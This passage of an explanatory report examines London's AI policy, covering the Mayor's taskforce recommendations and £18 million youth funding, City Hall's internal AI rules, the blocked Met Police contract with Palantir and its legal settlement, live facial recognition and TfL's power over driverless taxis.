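Lane-Fox co-founded the travel website lastminute.com and later served as a government digital adviser. Besides her and Thomas, the Mayor of London appointed two trade union officials, Adam Cantwell-Corn of the Trades Union Congress and Sara Gorton of UNISON, and Angie Ma, who co-founded the AI company Faculty. The other members were Gaia Marcus, who runs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI; Caroline Al-Beyerty, the City of London Corporation's finance chief; and John Amaechi, an organisational psychologist. The members had an advisory role and took about three months to make three recommendations. Khan accepted all three.

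The London AI Early Action System would combine official statistics, job advertisements, employers' reports and local evidence so that City Hall could spot a weakening occupation early. IFOW suggests tracking pay progression and moves between jobs as well as employment. It also wants to identify "gateway" roles, which teach transferable skills and lead to better work, because losing one of those would do more damage than losing a dead-end job. At a City Hall workshop, Londoners supported the idea provided that the system was public and covered carers, migrants and the self-employed as well as graduates in large firms.

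The London AI at Work Partnership would bring employers, unions, educators and London government together to redesign jobs. Employers would commit to involving staff before any significant use of AI. In City Hall's online survey of 1,227 people, 44% of employees said their employers had not consulted them, although the respondents chose to take part and may not be typical. Because the partnership would be voluntary, the firms that most need to change are the least likely to join. As Amaechi writes in *The Performance Case for Being Human*, policy can set incentives around the room where managers decide, but "it cannot enter it". BusinessLDN, which represents large employers, welcomed the focus on skills, better data and working with employers.

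GLA Economics presents the London Future Ready Guarantee as a way for young Londoners to demonstrate judgement, communication and similar abilities in a form that employers recognise. City Hall's announcement describes young people and employers solving real business problems together and designing new career paths. These could be parts of one scheme. As described so far, the Guarantee does not guarantee anyone a job. Its value will depend on whether employers hire people because of it, and City Hall has not said how many have agreed to do so.

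### The £18 million

When he accepted the recommendations, Khan announced £18 million for young people. City Hall reached its headline figure of £30 million by adding the £12 million for small firms announced in June.

The new money includes £10.5 million to extend Support for Young Londoners by two years. The programme is meant to help about 6,000 people who are not in education, employment or training, which works out at £1,750 each. Another £7.3 million continues and expands the London Careers Programme in about 725 secondary schools and colleges, or roughly £10,000 each. That could pay for better careers advice and more visits to employers.

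Both programmes existed already, and the announcement gives no separate budget for any of the three recommendations. The money also doesn't reach the group IFOW identified as most vulnerable. A school careers service does nothing for a 50-year-old administrator, and City Hall offered her only a commitment to "expand AI training for Londoners". Khan could do more for her through the adult skills budget he already controls.

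### What London wants from ministers

The Taskforce asked national government for more freedom over how London commissions training. It also wants to test "AI Transition Incentives" for employers who invest in helping staff adapt. BusinessLDN had raised the underlying problem of who should pay for retraining. A firm that trains a clerk for a new career pays the whole cost, but her next employer may get the benefit.

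When a London programme gets someone into work, most of the gain goes to the Treasury, through lower benefit payments and higher tax receipts. The Taskforce also wants London to keep and reinvest a share. This would reward successful programmes, but someone would have to estimate how many participants would have found jobs anyway. The last request, for "wider fiscal and policy flexibility", is too vague for a minister to accept or refuse.

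Khan asked to meet Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, to discuss the proposals. The government doesn't appear to have replied publicly. UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), a written answer to an MP on 8 September, gives the government's general position. In it, the minister Andrew Western listed national schemes, including a new AI Economics Institute and AI training for more than 400,000 young people. He did not mention passing powers to cities, though the MP hadn't asked about that.

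### Progress by December 2026

Western's answer also raises the question of what Khan's own training offer would add. Every adult in the UK can already take free AI courses through the government's AI Skills Boost, which aims to reach 10 million workers by 2030. Khan promised free training in January, and in April City Hall said an online version would arrive "later this year". It is unclear whether that version has opened. A course designed for clerical workers, with help finding a new job afterwards, would be more useful than another introduction to chatbots.

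The Early Action System is further along. Natan Doron, Khan's policy chief and main adviser on AI, told a conference in November that a dashboard tracking AI's effects would launch in the new year. Doron also said that work had begun on new routes into financial services jobs, according to *Can London get the best of AI* (Wright, 2026). Jaffer reports that City Hall was training young Londoners in "human capabilities" that AI will never be able to replace. That is a risky basis for a training policy, because AI has acquired many supposedly human abilities in the past few years. IFOW found only that employers now place more value on judgement and communication.

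Unemployment among Londoners aged 16 to 24 was just under 25% in November, the highest rate in the country and a nine-year high for the city. The Assembly's economy, culture and skills committee is investigating why. It held a session on AI that month, announced in London Assembly's *The impact of AI on youth unemployment* (2026). Oliver Nash of IFOW told the committee that AI was probably one cause of the fall in vacancies, but that how much it contributed "remains uncertain". He also pointed to higher National Insurance costs for employers, energy prices and changes to apprenticeships.

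City Hall's dashboard will have the same problem, because a fall in junior vacancies looks much the same whether AI or a payroll tax caused it. Khan can help an unemployed 20-year-old find work without knowing the cause, but he needs better evidence of it if he wants the Treasury to fund a policy on the grounds that AI made it necessary.

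## AI in policing, transport and City Hall

The voluntary Emerging Technology Charter is City Hall's main written standard for the AI that London's public bodies buy. In July 2020 Khan asked London's Chief Digital Officer and the Smart London Board, a group of technology advisers, to draft it. The December 2020 draft, the Greater London Authority's *An Emerging Technology Charter for London*, set out four principles for public bodies and their suppliers. They should work openly and explain in plain English what a technology does; respect equality and human rights, which includes looking for racial bias; handle data legally, ethically and securely; and help London recover from COVID-19. City Hall's later summary of the published version lists sustainability instead of COVID-19 recovery. The draft describes the Charter as a guide for conversations between buyers, makers and the public, "not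 a checklist". The Chief Digital Officer works with the teams that support innovation in public services, but the draft gives the post no power to stop a purchase.

City Hall was slower to write rules for its own staff. In October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT appeared, it had guidance on its intranet but no AI policy, according to the Greater London Authority's freedom of information reply, *FOI* (2023). It said it used no AI for decisions, press releases or policy documents and had no formal plans to introduce any. A year later its staff had no AI assistants such as Microsoft Copilot, according to the Greater London Authority's *FOI* (2024). Khan now urges small firms to find time for AI training, but according to the same 2024 reply, City Hall spent nothing on training its own staff to use AI in the 12 months to August 2024.

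By early 2025 City Hall had an AI policy but no full strategy or separate AI budget, according to the Greater London Authority's *FOI* (2025). Staff were looking into AI for transcribing meetings, analysing public consultations and running chatbots. City Hall said it wanted to publish details of the models and data it used through the government's register of public-sector algorithms. It also intended to develop a strategy with the other bodies in the GLA group, but doesn't appear to have published one by December 2026. The lack of a separate budget makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much City Hall spends on AI or whether the money is well spent.

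### What the Met wanted from Palantir

These documents played little part in the biggest AI decision the Mayor's office has faced. In spring 2026 the Met wanted to buy Unified Operational Analytics, a Palantir system that would have joined up separate police databases and automated much of the intelligence analysis. Local Government Lawyer's *London Mayor blocks £50m Metropolitan police deal with US tech company Palantir* puts the price at £25.3 million for 2026-27, with an optional second year at £24.8 million.

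*Unified Operational Analytics Procurement* (Jukes, 2026), a public letter from the Met's deputy commissioner to the deputy mayor for policing, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, set out the case for the new system. Jukes said one person could use it to search intelligence reports for about 50 names in an hour, a task that can take ten people eight hours. Analysing a seized phone would take two hours instead of 48. The Met forecast savings of £75.5 million over two years, or about £25 million after paying for the system. Only about £2 million of that net saving would have come in the first year.

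The Met already used Palantir's software on a smaller scale, to look for misconduct among its own officers and staff. It began a three-month pilot after a BBC documentary about the force in autumn 2025, and later extended it by three months. Jukes called the results "game changing". The software flagged 7,000 anomalies that might indicate error or manipulation, and the Met said it had also uncovered fraud, sexual misconduct and undeclared relationships. The Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, accused the Met of using AI "to spy on our members", according to Police Professional's *London mayor blocks proposed MPS contract with Palantir* (2026).

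Benali Hamdache, a Green member of the London Assembly, put the value of the Met's existing Palantir contracts at nearly £500,000, just below the level at which MOPAC normally has to approve a contract. The threshold is based on cost rather than risk, so a cheap system that searches officers' work phones can avoid this check. MOPAC's rules do let the deputy mayor take over decisions below the threshold if they are novel or contentious, and this one was arguably both.

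### Why MOPAC refused

Under MOPAC's *Scheme of Consent and Delegation* (2016), the deputy mayor must approve the business case for any spending of £500,000 or more and the procurement strategy for any contract of that size, including the criteria and method for choosing a supplier. She can then call in the proposed award. The earlier approvals matter because once the Met has picked a company, she can only accept the choice or make the Met start again.

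Comer-Schwartz refused the Palantir contract on 21 May 2026. She objected mainly that the Met had asked her to approve the award without first getting her approval for the strategy, which she called a "clear and serious breach" of the required procedure. She also wrote that the Met had not tested the market properly or shown that the contract was good value, according to Hackney Citizen's *City Hall scraps Met Police deal with Palantir* (2026). She doubted that the Met could find about £25 million a year without harming other parts of its budget. Novara Media's *Sadiq Khan Blocks £50m Palantir AI Deal With Met Police* (2026) adds that she saw "legal and reputation risks" for both the Met and the Mayor.

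The Met's own timeline supports her on the first point. Its executive committee endorsed the commercial approach on 31 March and agreed to seek MOPAC's approval in parallel. By 10 April the Met had finished its search and found only one supplier, and the committee had conditionally approved a contract with it. Jukes said that MOPAC's representative didn't object to the parallel approach on 31 March. He also listed weeks of briefings, a 21-page assurance note and answers to 49 questions. That is good evidence that MOPAC knew about the plan, but the rules required MOPAC's approval, and the Met never had it. Jukes regarded this as a disagreement about internal rules and denied that the Met had broken the law.

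The argument about competition is harder to settle. The Met bought through a Crown Commercial Service framework, a list of suppliers already vetted by central government. Public bodies use such frameworks to buy everything from electricity to police vehicles. The Met compared the listed companies on paper and found one that met its specification. MOPAC could reasonably reply that being on the list doesn't show that a company offers the best deal on a particular contract, and that a narrow enough specification will always produce a single candidate. But the Met also had a point when it said that American competitors were only beginning to set up in Britain and that their products weren't yet mature.

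Police Professional also reported that MOPAC feared becoming too dependent on one company's technology. The fear was reasonable, and in June MPs on the Commons science and technology committee raised the same concern about Palantir's work across the public sector. However, Jukes says this concern was not in the refusal letter. He also says the Met had answered MOPAC's questions about it, and that a one-year contract with an optional second year would have limited the risk. A short contract helps only if the Met can move its data and working practices to another system when the contract ends.

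### The trouble with "London's values"

Khan's office had raised a different objection in April, a month before the refusal. A spokesperson said the Mayor would be concerned about spending public money on "firms who act contrary to London's values", as reported in *Sadiq Khan Moves to Block Met Police Deal With Palantir* (Midlane, 2026). Palantir supplies the Israeli military and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and hundreds of thousands of people had signed a petition against its British public contracts.

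Khan was much more guarded on the day of the refusal. He told the Assembly that the Procurement Act 2023 stops public bodies from "picking and choosing suppliers" and limits the grounds for excluding them, and said he was being "deliberately careful". City Hall sources told Hackney Citizen that Khan was expected to raise with ministers the wider question of whether ethics should count in procurement.

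Michael Ellis, a former Conservative attorney general, thought the decision rested "at least in part, on Khan's political sensibilities", according to City AM's *Palantir to sue Khan over blocked Met police contract*. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain, accused Khan of "putting politics over public safety", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Palantir moves to sue Mayor of London over blocked Met AI contract*. The spokesperson's remark made these accusations easy to believe, and Palantir would have had a much weaker case if Khan had kept quiet in April.

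### The court case and the settlement

Palantir filed a High Court claim in June, arguing that MOPAC had wrongly taken the company's "values and ethics" into account, according to Reuters' *Palantir says UK police contract wrongly blocked over perceived ‘values’* (2026). It asked the court to quash the refusal and order MOPAC to award it the contract. MOPAC's lawyers replied that the Met's procurement strategy was unlawful, or at least carried an unacceptable risk of being unlawful, so MOPAC had no realistic alternative to refusing. This went further than the dispute over internal rules that Jukes had described.

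Jewish News' *Sadiq Khan’s emails to be searched in Palantir legal battle* reported that MOPAC had agreed to a search of Khan's emails and messages from September 2025 to late May 2026 as part of the case. MOPAC had at first resisted because the deputy mayor, not Khan, had made the decision. It had also confirmed that Khan's communications director at the time "initiated" press briefings about the refusal.

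The two sides settled on 14 October, about three months before the full hearing, and both withdrew their allegations. In a joint statement, MOPAC said that it had not based its decision on Palantir's values or ethics, and that reports of the spokesperson's remark "could have incorrectly created the impression" that it had. Khan, who had praised Anthropic for its principles seven months earlier, separately praised Palantir's "significant contribution to jobs and investment". *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’* (Prinsley, 2026) reported that the case is understood to have cost taxpayers up to £3.3 million.

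The headlines called this a climbdown, which was true on values, but MOPAC gave up very little on the contract itself, since its refusal stands and Palantir has to compete again. *Khan climbdown* (Koopman, 2026) notes that Palantir had also sued to repair its reputation and protect its chances of future work, and the outcome helped with both. No judge has ruled on what influenced MOPAC's decision. The Met's procedural failure was enough to justify the refusal, but that doesn't show whether MOPAC would have been as strict with a less controversial company.

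Palantir has continued to work for the Met. In June MOPAC let the force extend the misconduct pilot for at least 12 months at a cost of £2 million, according to *Sadiq Khan Backtracks on Blocking Palantir From Met Contract* (Sheera, 2026). Because the Police Federation objected to this system, it had welcomed MOPAC's earlier intervention. Palantir will have more than a year's experience with the Met's data when it bids for the larger contract, which may give it an advantage over newcomers.

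The Met opened the new procurement in September. Under its notice, *Unified Operational Analytics*, the Met can award several contracts instead of one and expects the process to run through early 2027, although Jukes had wanted it finished within three months. A supplier briefing on 1 October was full, according to techUK's *Metropolitan Police Service* (2026). That suggests other companies are interested, but the bids will be a better test of the Met's claim that only Palantir could do the work, because attending a free briefing is much easier than meeting the specification.

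### The Assembly's questions

The London Assembly's police and crime committee questioned Comer-Schwartz on 17 June, in a hearing announced in the Assembly's *Questions over "clear and serious breach" of procurement rules* (2026). She said "I make no apologies" for checking large amounts of spending. Susan Hall, the committee's Conservative chair, asked her whether she would apologise when the Met had to make more cuts. According to *Deputy mayor questioned over blocked Palantir deal*, Comer-Schwartz also told the Liberal Democrat Gareth Roberts that she had not yet seen the Met's list of possible cuts.

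The Met had to lose 1,150 posts to balance its budget whether or not it bought the software. It had counted on the system to cover about 500 of them, mostly by reducing office work, and Jukes said the Met would now have to find those 500 in frontline services. The refusal affected where the cuts would fall more than how many there would be. The deputy mayor should still have known what those cuts might be before she decided. The London Assembly's *Police and Crime Committee Letter on tough choices* (2026) records that Hall wrote to her in July to ask for details.

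In September the Assembly passed a motion urging Khan to support investment in British alternatives to large foreign technology suppliers (the London Assembly's *After Palantir, Assembly calls for greater investment in British businesses* (2026)). This might eventually reduce the Met's dependence on American companies, but it won't produce a rival bidder by early 2027. In November the budget and performance committee wrote about how MOPAC judges whether AI tools are worth the money (the London Assembly's *Budget and Performance Committee letter on value for money of AI tools* (2026)). MOPAC needs a good way to judge this before it sees the new bids, because the Met's case for the software rested largely on its own savings forecasts. The police and crime committee announced a session with outside experts on AI in frontline policing in December (the London Assembly's *The future of policing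 with AI* (2026)).

### Live facial recognition

The Met's most visible use of AI is live facial recognition. Cameras, usually on a van, film people walking past, and software compares their faces with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If the software finds a likely match, an officer decides whether to stop the person. The Met says it immediately deletes everyone else's biometric data.

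Khan has broadly supported the technology within limits. In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent group that advises City Hall, set conditions for its use. The Met had to show that the software would not introduce racial or gender bias, justify each deployment as necessary and proportionate, and train the people operating it.

The Met says it scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, made 962 arrests and had ten false alerts. Almost nobody scanned is on a watchlist, so the errors are better compared with the number of alerts than with the number of faces. If each arrest followed an alert, false alerts were at most about 1% of all alerts, which is low. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure bias reliably, but the pattern is worrying given the Met's history on race.

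Officers had earlier stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, in central London after the software wrongly matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. In response, Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. Campaigners object that police treat everyone who passes the cameras as a potential suspect and have too much freedom to decide where to put the cameras. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force's rules left officers too much discretion.

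The High Court upheld the Met's policy on 21 April 2026, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* says the court found the safeguards "clear, precise and effective". In it, the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, called the ruling an important victory for public safety. The ruling leaves open how much scanning London should have, which Khan can influence only indirectly, through the Met's budget and the policing plan he issues.

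### Driverless taxis

TfL can veto driverless taxi services in London, which is a stronger power than City Hall has over most uses of AI. Companies can already test self-driving cars on British roads with a safety driver ready to take over, and TfL can't forbid it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, national government decides whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself and whether the operator of a commercial service with nobody at the wheel can have a permit to carry passengers. But if the service resembles a taxi or minicab, national government needs TfL's consent to issue a permit for London.

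Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and the British company Wayve have announced plans for London. TfL could reasonably ask them how their cars would affect congestion, whether wheelchair users could get in, and how passengers would get help, but it would have less reason to repeat the national safety tests. City Hall's draft Charter praised TfL's existing guidance on trials of autonomous vehicles as an example of keeping boroughs and residents informed. A permanent fleet could add traffic and take work from drivers for years, so TfL needs to consider more than keeping people informed.

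This is also one of the few areas where Khan could directly slow the loss of jobs to AI. More than 100,000 people hold licences to drive London's taxis and minicabs, and IFOW found that transport workers have fewer alternatives than average. But a company could challenge a refusal in court, and TfL would probably struggle to defend one made only to protect drivers from competition.

### Which decisions used an AI standard?

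The ethics panel wrote conditions specifically for live facial recognition, the Met has a detailed policy on it, and a court has examined that policy. Rowley told MOPAC's policing board in June that the Met had begun to use the same approach for the Palantir system, so the Met evidently thinks the approach can work for other kinds of AI.

MOPAC refused the Palantir contract under ordinary spending rules that could equally have blocked a contract for police vans. Its officials asked about data protection, control of the data and public trust, and a member of the ethics panel attended one of the meetings, but MOPAC didn't give any of these concerns as a reason for the refusal. The notice for the new procurement doesn't mention the Charter, and suppliers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to attend the first briefing. Confidentiality is normal when police discuss their systems, but it is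 in tension with the Charter's first principle, openness. For driverless taxis, the main controls are national safety law and TfL's power to withhold consent.

A binding AI standard could have helped Khan with Palantir. The Procurement Act lets a public body choose between bids using criteria that relate to the contract. MOPAC could therefore require any supplier to show who can see the data, how officers will check the software's conclusions, and how the Met could switch to another system. Marking a company down for its work with a foreign army would be much harder to justify. Khan would probably have to persuade ministers to change the law before such work could count against a bidder, but he can put the other requirements into the new contract without their permission.
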